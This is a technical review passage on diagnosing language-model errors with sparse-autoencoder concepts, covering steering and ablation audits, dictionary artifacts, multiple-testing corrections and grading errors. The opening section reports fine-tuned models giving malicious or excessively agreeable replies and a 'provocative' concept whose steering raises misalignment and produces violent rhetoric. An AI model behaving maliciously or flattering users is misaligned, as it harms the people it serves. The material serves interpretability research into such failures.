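Attribution is only an estimate, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing also tested the concepts by steering. They took the top 100 concepts by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference, subtracted each one from the failing model and added each one to a separate, aligned model, then had GPT-5 grade the new replies. In both cases, more of the concepts chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from the misbehaviour, and their average effects were larger.

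The same concept had the largest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it also increased misbehaviour more than steering with any other concept in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model in the misalignment case initially showed no misbehaviour. The words closest to the concept's direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

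Surprisingly, the same concept matters for both malice and excessive agreement, possibly because both kinds of failed reply are more emphatic than the acceptable ones. Pairing would not remove that difference. Steering with the concept also produced violent and extreme rhetoric, which a grader looking for malice would likely mark as misaligned. Comparing pairs of replies with a similar tone would show whether the concept contributes anything beyond tone.

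The 53% and 40% figures come from adding a concept to a model that was behaving well, so they don't show that the concept caused the original failures. Subtracting concepts from the failing model tests this more directly, and subtracting many of the top 100 did reduce misbehaviour. But steering subtracts a chosen amount of a concept, which may be more than the model had, so it is not the same as removing what was active.

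The two rankings also differed in both what they compared and whether they used gradients. The activation ranking compared the failing model with the aligned one, while the attribution ranking compared two kinds of reply from the failing model alone. The activation ranking could therefore include concepts that fine-tuning had changed for other reasons, such as those for medical vocabulary. The results show that the new procedure as a whole found stronger concepts than the old one, but not how much of the improvement came from using gradients. To find out, an analyst could rank concepts by their activation on the failed replies minus their activation on the acceptable ones, all in the failing model, and steer with the top 100.

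### Errors on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make the margin easy to measure, but a model can fail them for many reasons unrelated to the subject. It might choose option A too often, or its answer might depend on the words "Final answer:". A concept that responds to such details could predict errors even if it has nothing to do with the subject.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried to remove these concepts before testing any of them. They presented each question in three prompt formats, with the options in their original order and up to three others, and recorded activations from two Gemma 3 models. They then gave every sufficiently active concept four scores, which measured how much its activation depended on

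- the letter of the correct answer, comparing versions of the same question in the same format
- the prompt format, comparing versions with the same question and order
- the order of the options
- the text itself, such as its length, subject or vocabulary.

They converted each score to a percentile among the concepts in the same setting and took the highest of the four percentiles as the concept's artifact risk. A concept failed the filter if this risk exceeded 0.80 in any setting that contributed to its ranking.

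The filter is strict, but it measures a concept's dependence on format only relative to other concepts. If the four percentiles were independent, 59% of the concepts would exceed 0.80 on at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁴) and be removed, even if every concept depended on format only weakly. If every concept depended on format heavily, some would still pass. The filter can also remove a real cause of failure. If a model fails because it prefers the first option, a developer would want to find the concept behind that preference, but that concept would probably fail the test for answer order.

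They trained probes to predict wrong answers, margins and uncertainty, then combined the concepts' rankings across the probes to find concepts related to errors. This produced 81,304 candidates from the questions, options, final prompt tokens and generated reasoning. Only 2,205 passed the filter and several other requirements, including supporting evidence from at least two datasets. They kept the top 300, then narrowed these to 55 by checking whether each concept's direction raised the logit of the correct letter or of its strongest rival. This check measures only a concept's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

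They compared the 55 concepts with random active ones. In each setting, they edited each concept on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. These results are pooled across edits to the question and the options.

| Measure | Selected concepts | Random concepts | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.041 (0.014 to 0.067) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 0.189% | 0.058% | 0.132 points (0.024 to 0.257) |
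| Correct answers broken | 0.158% | 0.089% | 0.069 points (−0.055 to 0.191) |

The selected concepts repaired wrong answers about three times as often as the random ones, but most of this advantage comes from repairing the same answers with more than one edit. Each combination of a concept and a prompt went through five edits, so one combination could supply several repairs. The 35 repairs by selected concepts came from 14 combinations, and the 8 by random concepts came from 8. Only combinations that started with a wrong answer can produce a repair, about 3,700 for the selected concepts and 2,800 for the random ones. At least one edit repaired 0.38% of these combinations with selected concepts and 0.29% with random concepts.

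The size and context of the edits also explain part of the difference in margin. After adjusting for these, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a clear advantage only for edits to the options, where the difference was 0.049. For edits to the question, the difference was 0.008, with an interval that included zero.

### Why the repairs were so rare

More than nine in ten of the models' errors were confident, meaning that the model gave a wrong option a probability of at least 0.70. Averaged over the datasets, the smaller model answered 56.2% of the test prompts incorrectly and made confident errors on 52.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 41.4% and 39.3%. In a confident error, the correct option has a probability of at most 0.30, so the margin is at most ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. Edits moved the margin by 0.19 on average, about as often in the wrong direction as in the right one.

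On average, raising a selected concept by one standard deviation changed the margin by 0.164, and raising it by four changed the margin by 0.268. But the change grew steadily with strength in only 51.8% of the combinations of concept and prompt, so stronger steering is not a dependable way to correct the answers.

Editing also did not work best where activations predicted errors best. In a separate set of probes, activations at the final prompt token distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.569 for the question. But editing the selected concepts at the final token moved the margin less than editing random ones (0.154 compared with 0.237), and it repaired two answers while breaking nine. Activations there may just record a decision the model has mostly made already.

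The audit also included concepts chosen from the text of the correct option and the strongest wrong option. An analyst can find these concepts only by knowing the correct answer. Even with this advantage, editing them repaired 6 answers and broke 14.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that their concepts reflect "context-dependent answer competition" rather than the mechanism that makes the model wrong. If a concept caused a type of error, weakening it should raise the margin fairly consistently, including when the options appear in a different order. The unstable directions and near-equal numbers of repairs and breakages described earlier don't fit that pattern. The concepts seem to affect how the options compete in a given prompt, without generally favouring the wrong one.

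This conclusion applies only to single concepts, and an error could depend on several at once. Of the 55 concepts left after the filter, 26 still carried a warning for format or subject matter. The problem was far more common among concepts from the adapted version of HalluSAE, the method for detecting false answers. Of these, 95.5% exceeded the risk limit in every setting where the method had chosen them. HalluSAE predicted errors well, with an AUROC of 0.775, but 100 random concepts did almost as well, with 0.761.

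### GPT-2 and "the keys"

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a much simpler task called indirect object identification. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated 300 prompts by randomly combining names, places, sentence patterns and eight objects. GPT-2 small produced the correct name in 239 cases (79.7%) and failed in 61.

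The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found that GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. In the earlier study, the correct name had an average probability of 49%, so much of the remaining probability could have gone to words that are not names. Some of the new failures may be ordinary continuations such as "the" rather than confusion between Mary and John.

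For each of 24,576 concepts at one layer, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged the activation over the last three tokens of each prompt. They ranked the concepts by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages for failures and successes divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value of 0.8 is large, and 105 concepts exceeded it in one direction or the other. The top concept, whose label concerned encryption and security keys, had a value of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

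In the terms of saliency weighting, this concept looks like a spectacular weakness. Its activation-weighted score is

(239 × 0.18) / (239 × 0.18 + 61 × 10.28) = 0.06

compared with an overall accuracy of 0.80. Frequency weighting gives 0.07, because the concept was active on 45 prompts and the model got three of them right. An analyst could easily conclude that a stray association with cryptography was disrupting the model's reasoning.

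The 45 prompts were the ones with "the keys" as the object. GPT-2 failed 93.3% of them and 7.5% of the other prompts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first considered the cryptography explanation but abandoned it because of the results of three tests.

They first ablated the concept at every token of the 45 prompts. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, as the model lost one of its three correct answers. It should have risen if the concept were disrupting the answers. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change.

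They then compared SAE concepts with the raw internal states as predictors of failure. The top concept alone reached an AUROC of 0.839. The top 100 together reached 0.927, and the 768 numbers of the raw internal state reached 0.929. They had chosen the 100 concepts using all the prompts, including those later held out for testing, so their AUROC is probably slightly too high. The top concept does no better than a simple rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys", which has an AUROC of 0.838. That rule catches 42 of the 61 failures with three false alarms.

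Finally, they repeated the analysis on prompts generated with different random seeds. Across five sets, including the original, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the cryptography concept ranked first in only one. The concepts that replaced it were already among the original top five, with values from 2.78 to 2.90. They were nearly tied, so small differences between the sets changed their order. An analyst should treat them as a group of concepts that respond to the same word.

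This group also limits what the ablation can show. Adding the next nine concepts to the top one didn't improve the prediction of failure, which suggests that all ten carry much the same information. If several of them interfere with the answer, removing one might change very little. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports a similar effect in the same model. Removing the three attention heads that contribute most to the correct name shrank the gap between the names' logits by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also measured only whether the answer was right, so they could have missed a change in this gap. Ablating the whole group and recording the gap would be a stronger test.

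Excluding the 45 prompts left only 19 failures to analyse, and only five concepts differed significantly between failures and successes, down from 146.

### Comparing the conclusions

The effects of single concepts look very different in the three audits, partly because the audits used different interventions. Steering can add a concept to every token, even if the model hardly used that concept before, while ablation can only remove what was already there.

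The kind of failure probably matters too. Many different replies count as malicious, so pushing a model towards a harsher manner can easily raise the rate of malicious replies. A multiple-choice question has only one correct option, so steering the model away from one wrong answer may lead it to another, and doing so doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

The audits also support different claims about the prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing held each prompt fixed, so they could find concepts that favour a bad reply over an acceptable one, but not which words in a prompt make bad replies more likely. Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the format and the order of the options, but not the content of the questions, so they could identify concepts that depend on format or order. In the GPT-2 audit, a random generator chose the objects, so the claim that mentioning "the keys" lowers accuracy is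 nearly as secure as the result of a randomised experiment. However, that audit could not establish which concepts, if any, mediate the effect.

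## When the weights mislead, and how to check

The cryptography concept in the GPT-2 audit had a score of 0.06, and only further tests showed that it probably wasn't disrupting the model's answers. Scores can also mislead for other reasons. The concept behind an error may have been inactive, or the dictionary may have no single direction for it. An ablation can hide a real cause, a concept can look like a cause by chance, and some of the answers marked wrong may be right.

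### Concepts that should have been active

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions containing the word "not". A "negation" concept is active on eight of them, and the model answers all eight correctly. On the other two, the concept's activation is zero, and the model answers incorrectly, as if the "not" were absent. The activation-weighted score for "negation" is 1.00, even though mishandled negation caused both errors. Frequency weighting gives the same score, as does any weight that multiplies activation by slope.

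To notice the problem, the analyst has to choose questions without using the concept's activation. A text search for "not" finds all ten questions. The model answered 80% of them correctly, and the concept was inactive on both failures. The analyst can then pair each failed question with a similar one that the model answered correctly, list the concepts active only in the successful run, and copy their activations into the failed run. If this corrects the answer, restoring the missing concept was enough to repair it. The same edit should not change the answers to questions without a negation. If it does, the edit may simply be strong enough to change the output regardless of the question.

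A model can also use a concept's absence as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. A neuron can do this if a detector for such snouts suppresses it and some other input activates it. Attribution on pictures of setters can't reveal this, because those pictures don't contain the other snout. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds, where the snout gets a negative value. For a language model, the equivalent would be to compute the wrong answer's attribution on other questions and look for concepts that strongly oppose it and were missing from the failed item. Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they warn that noise can also produce negative attributions.

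An SAE can output zero for a concept that the model represents. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k concepts with the highest encoder scores at each token and sets all the others to zero. A concept just below the cutoff gets a zero even if the model represents it almost as strongly as before. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which concepts stayed active. In their largest SAE for GPT-2, common concepts stayed active 95.6% of the time and rare ones 58.5%. Paraphrasing deactivated 94.1% of the active concepts nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the SAE reconstruct the internal states more accurately, but lowered the rate at which rare concepts stayed active by about 15 percentage points.

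Some of these concepts may represent wording that the paraphrase removed, so their loss is not necessarily a fault. Still, an analyst who finds a concept missing from a failed item should check the concept's encoder score before the selection. Averaging the concept's activation over several paraphrases of the item also helps.

### Concepts divided among several directions

Dictionaries can also split a weakness into pieces too small to notice. Suppose a model is 70% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on the 100 items where a "dates" concept is active. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the gap is three standard errors. If a larger dictionary replaces "dates" with five narrower concepts, each active on 20 of those items with the same 55% accuracy, the standard error for each is about 11 points. The gap is now only 1.3 standard errors, and none of the five would stand out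 in a ranking of thousands of concepts.

A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses altogether, rather than only dividing the same information more finely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved directions from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions for one layer of GPT-2 small. Some of the added directions improved the reconstruction by supplying missing information, while others made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had.

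Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the directions of other SAEs, to see whether concepts could be broken down further. An "Einstein" concept split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which rewards combining concepts. A small dictionary might have three colours and three shapes and activate two concepts for each object, while a larger one can have nine concepts such as "blue square" and activate only one. If a model fails on everything blue, the failure falls under one concept in the small dictionary but is spread over three in the large one. If the model fails only on blue squares, the large dictionary is better. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

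Absorption can leave "mammal" off whenever "pig" is on, which distorts ablations as well as activation weights. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports a test on artificial data in which the specific concept's direction became the sum of the specific and general directions. If the same happened with "pig", setting it to zero would also remove "mammal" from the internal state, and the causal weight of "pig" would include the effect of both concepts.

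*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains why training favours this. If two perpendicular directions of length 1 are both present with strength 1, representing them separately takes activations that add up to 2. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the same state equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

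Scoring a group of concepts together remedies both faults. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find such groups in image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They start from a human label such as "striped belly", choose the concept whose activity best matches it, set aside the images that concept covers, and repeat with the remaining images until the match stops improving. An analyst could do the same with a list of questions about dates, then count an item if any concept in the group is active.

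Larger dictionaries produce better matches partly by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the match that an untrained SAE achieves. They also test each group on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so the researchers favour moderate sizes.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of the internal state that an SAE fails to rebuild may contain the cause of an error, and no concept score will reflect it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the internal state predicts a large part of this remainder, so it isn't just noise. The SAE's training text also seems to matter for a specialised benchmark. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained on clinical text, and finds that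 the general ones leave behind more linear structure, which an SAE could in principle have captured.

Neither result shows that the remainder changes answers. To test that, the analyst can predict failures on held-out items from the concepts and again from the raw internal state. If the raw state predicts them much better, the dictionary is probably missing something relevant. The analyst can also rerun the items with the rebuilt state in place of the original to see how many answers depend on what the SAE left out.

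Nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial internal states from 3,200 known features. About 20 were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real models. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A rare skill could therefore have no concept of its own even in an SAE that reconstructs the states fairly well.

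Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B do better than partly random ones. In one partly random dictionary, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its concept labels predicted activations with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionary, and it was equally good for editing specific facts.

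The term "partly random" overstates how random these directions are, which favors the critics' argument. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned in training, which is high in a space of thousands of dimensions. Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse at editing, scoring 0.57–0.62 compared with 0.72–0.74 for trained ones. But in a dictionary whose activation patterns came from a random projection, about 30% of the concepts still had label scores above 0.7, so a readable label is weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

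Published benchmark scores are not much help in choosing a better dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures in SAEBench. Two of them test whether zeroing a small group of concepts removes one kind of information and leaves the rest intact, which is what an ablation in error analysis requires. With the largest groups, of 500 concepts, SAEs scored lower on both measures as training went on. Chanin also compared four variants of one design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants by more than random variation, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Repeating the error analysis with a second dictionary is safer than trusting a small difference in benchmark scores.

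The TopK cutoff causes another problem when an analyst traces a harmful concept back to earlier ones. The usual tool, an attribution graph, uses gradients to estimate how a concept in one layer affects those in the next. This estimate relies on the same concepts staying active after the intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Zeroing one concept changed which concepts were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and the concepts that became active or inactive accounted for most of the total change in activations.

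Li therefore built a version that applies the cutoff again after the predicted change. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the typical error from 74% of the true change to 12%. Surprisingly, the improved graph was worse at predicting the effect on the model's output. Concepts that turn on or off jump between zero and the cutoff value, and these jumps add up to a larger change than the model's internal state undergoes. Part of the change the graph predicts therefore comes from the SAE's cutoff rule. The change in the answer's margin is a safer target for explaining an error, and rerunning the model gives it exactly.

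### Labels that misname a concept

Even a sound direction can have a misleading label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a concept labelled "references to coffee" that responds to the token "coff" and also makes that token more likely in the output. If a model did badly on questions about funerals, coffee might be wrongly listed as one of its weaknesses.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which texts written to fit the label didn't activate the concept. One label described web development instructions, but the concept was specific to the programming language Dart. Another described third-person singular verbs, but the concept responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing new texts is a good way to catch such mistakes, as long as the analyst includes near misses. For example, if a concept labeled "coffee" actually responds to the letters "coff",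 sentences about coffee would not expose the error, but one about a coffin would.

In late layers, the texts that activate a concept are often too varied to suggest a name. *SAE Interprets MoE* labels such concepts by the words they promote or suppress, as "Say X" or "Don't Say X". An analyst can learn more from these labels about how the concept might have affected the answer, but they describe only its direct effect on the output.

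Steering can test whether a label also describes what the concept does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a concept whose most strongly activating texts contain disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". In a test at five strengths, subtracting more of the concept did not steadily reduce these disclaimers, although it should have if the concept simply produced them. The highest strength also made the text very repetitive. Only 12 of 96 replies were lexically intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. An automatic detector flagged no degenerate text, so an analyst should read some of the steered answers before interpreting their scores.

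### Ablations that hide a cause

An ablation can show no effect because the rest of the model makes up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and could teach a model to cope with missing parts.

Redundancy has the same result even without compensation. Suppose a model answers wrongly whenever concept A or concept B is active. The table shows how many answers each ablation corrects on 100 items.

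| Active concepts | Items | Original answers | Repaired by removing A | Repaired by removing B | Repaired by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 10 | Wrong | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 40 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | 100 | | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Removing the concepts one at a time seems to explain only 20 of the 60 errors. Both concepts are active on the other 40 items, where A and B each get a causal weight of zero even though together they caused all 40 errors.

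Testing all pairs would reveal this, but a shortlist of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs. A quicker method is to remove the whole shortlist and then restore one concept at a time. If removing everything repairs the 60 errors, restoring A alone brings back 50 of them, and so does restoring B alone. Restoration misses errors that require both concepts, because restoring either one alone does not bring them back. Removing either one does repair those errors, so an analyst who runs both tests can detect both patterns. Removing 100 concepts at once is a drastic edit, so the analyst should also remove 100 randomly chosen active concepts for comparison.

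Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that other parts of the model step in after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the margin between the two answers. Then they varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured the contribution of 81 later components. For most components, it followed a straight line:

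contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the value for the opposite answer. A negative γ means that the component always opposes the signal, even in a normal run. Of the 81 components, 52 were such counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

Suppose the neurons contribute 4 to the margin, and a counterweight has an own part of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5. In a normal run the counterweight contributes −1, for a total of 3. Removing the signal leaves only the counterweight's own part of +0.5, so the margin falls by 2.5 rather than 4. The counterweight responds to the signal in the same way throughout, though the change can look like a backup switching on.

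Intermediate strengths can help distinguish the two explanations. A counterweight's contribution changes steadily as the signal weakens, while a backup that switches on should keep its contribution flat at first and then increase it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at three strengths, and the lines predicted the results at two new strengths fairly well. They chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They didn't test SAE concepts.

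Ablating a neuron by setting it to 0 can do more than remove its signal. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which is which. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement puts it 4 units below the midpoint, while the false statement's own value is only 1 below. The edit therefore replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" at four times its natural strength. On the false statement, the same edit makes an already correct signal four times as strong. Setting the activation to 4 instead would remove the signal in both cases.

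This matters mainly for concepts that are active almost everywhere, as does the choice between zero and mean ablation. An analyst should first record the range of activations on comparable prompts, then choose a replacement within that range.

### Concepts that separate failures by chance

Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 concepts that are unrelated to the model's errors and 100 that are related. If an analyst tests each concept at the 5% level, about 800 of the unrelated ones will appear significant. If the test also detects 80 of the related ones, the list will have about 880 concepts, and about 91% of them will be false positives.

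Testing on held-out items removes many of these false concepts. The analyst divides the benchmark before looking at any scores, selects concepts on one part and tests them on the other. About 40 of the 800 false concepts will pass a second test at the 5% level, along with 64 of the real ones if the test is as sensitive as the first. This list is much better, but 38% of it is still false, so the second test needs a correction too. Questions built from the same template should go into the same part, because otherwise some held-out items will be near copies of those used for selection.

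The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 16,000 concepts this requires a p-value below about 0.000003, which few real weaknesses would reach on a benchmark of ordinary size. Controlling the false discovery rate is less demanding, because it limits the expected share of false concepts in the list instead of the chance of having any. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the p-values and looks for the longest list whose largest p-value is at most

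q × (length of list) / (number of concepts tested)

where q is the acceptable share, such as 10%. For a list of 50 out of 16,000, the limit is about 0.0003. Chance alone would put about 5 of 16,000 unrelated concepts below that, which is a tenth of the list.

The concepts in a dictionary overlap, so their p-values are not independent. A permutation test takes this into account. The analyst groups questions by difficulty, shuffles the item scores within each group, recomputes every concept's score, and records the most extreme one, repeating the shuffle a thousand times. If a concept's original score is more extreme than 95% of the recorded scores, it is unlikely to be extreme just because many concepts were tested. Shuffling within groups matters because concepts that only mark hard questions would otherwise pass.

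### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method that creates a fake version of each concept, called a knockoff. The knockoff is a column of made-up activations that has the same correlations with the other concepts as the original, but is generated without using the outcome.

A regression then predicts the outcome from the originals and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Each concept gets a statistic W, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a concept adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects all the concepts with W at or above t, where t is the lowest threshold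 for which

(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 concepts are at or above t and 3 are at or below −t, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a target of 10%.

Because the knockoffs preserve correlations between concepts, the method tests whether a concept adds information about the model's failures beyond what the others provide. A concept that correlates with failure only because it accompanies another concept should not pass the test if that other concept is in the regression.

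Enkhbayar applied the method to film reviews labeled positive or negative, using 4,096 sentences and one layer of Pythia-70M. The procedure needs more items than concepts, so the test covered only the 512 of 32,768 concepts with the highest average activation. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512. For error analysis, the item scores would replace the review labels.

The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs match the originals' whole distribution, but these knockoffs were drawn from a normal distribution. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the copies are easy to tell from the originals, which weakens the guarantee. The 10% is also an average over repetitions, so this particular list could exceed it. The method controls false inclusions but not omissions, so a real but weak concept could easily miss the threshold. The result therefore doesn't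 support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the concepts carry no relevant signal.

Choosing concepts by average activation also excludes most rare ones. One rare concept, active on only 5% of the sentences, had the third-highest W, so the 32,256 concepts that the test left out may include others with a high W.

### Wrongly graded answers

All the methods so far take the item scores as given. Suppose a grader rejects a share a of the correct answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones. The concept score changes to

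observed score = b + (1 − a − b) × true score

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two concepts shrinks to 17. The order stays the same if the grader makes these mistakes equally often for every concept.

Grading mistakes can change the order of the concepts if they depend on the subject or format. For example, a grader whose reference answer is "0.5" might reject "1/2". If the model answers 90% of fraction questions correctly and the grader rejects 30% of those correct answers, the observed score is 63%. "Fractions" then looks like a weakness, and a held-out test will confirm it because the grader makes the same mistake there. Ablating the concept might also appear to repair answers by changing them to a format the grader accepts.

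Grading errors distort an analysis of failures more when the model is accurate. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 items right and the grader rejects 3% of the correct answers, about 78 answers will be marked wrong, and about 28 of those, over a third, will be correct.

Language models used as graders can do much worse than this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines cases in which a grader gave a score of 0 to a model's description of an internal concept. Only 27.7% were genuine model errors with no other explanation. The other causes included faulty reference labels, grader mistakes, and concepts too rarely active to describe. Ordinary test questions have clearer answers than descriptions of concepts, so this figure may not be typical.

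For each low-scoring concept, someone who doesn't know the original grades should read and regrade the answers to the most heavily weighted items, including those marked correct. Regrading only the answers marked wrong would bias the result, because it can only raise the score.

### A checklist for a suspected weakness

After correcting the grades, an analyst can run the following tests in order. The first four don't require changing the model's internal state, so they can shorten the list with little effort.

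1. Test the concept on held-out items, with a correction for the number of concepts that reached this stage. The items should have played no part in choosing the concept or writing its label.

2. Compare it with random concepts that are active about as often and as strongly and have a similar effective sample size. If many of them score as low, the concept isn't special, however convincing its label.

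3. Repeat the analysis with a second dictionary, preferably of a different size. Match concepts by the items on which they are active, since labels are unreliable, and allow for one concept to correspond to several. If the weakness disappears, the first dictionary may have produced it.

4. Try to predict the failures from the text alone, using simple properties such as keywords, topic and length. Karvonen and colleagues note that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. If the word "keys" predicts failure as well as the concept does, the finding is about the word.

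5. Intervene on the concept within its natural range of activation, at several strengths, alone and as part of a group. Count the answers repaired and broken, and make edits of the same size to the random concepts from the second test. If nothing happens, try restoring concepts after removing the group, and check whether the failed items lacked a concept that similar successful ones had.

6. Edit the prompts so that only the property named in the label changes, in both directions. Adding a negation to a question should activate the "negation" concept, and removing it should switch the concept off. The correct answer may change with the edit, so each version needs its own grade. If accuracy falls when the property is present but the concept doesn't respond, the weakness is real and the analyst has attached it to the wrong concept.
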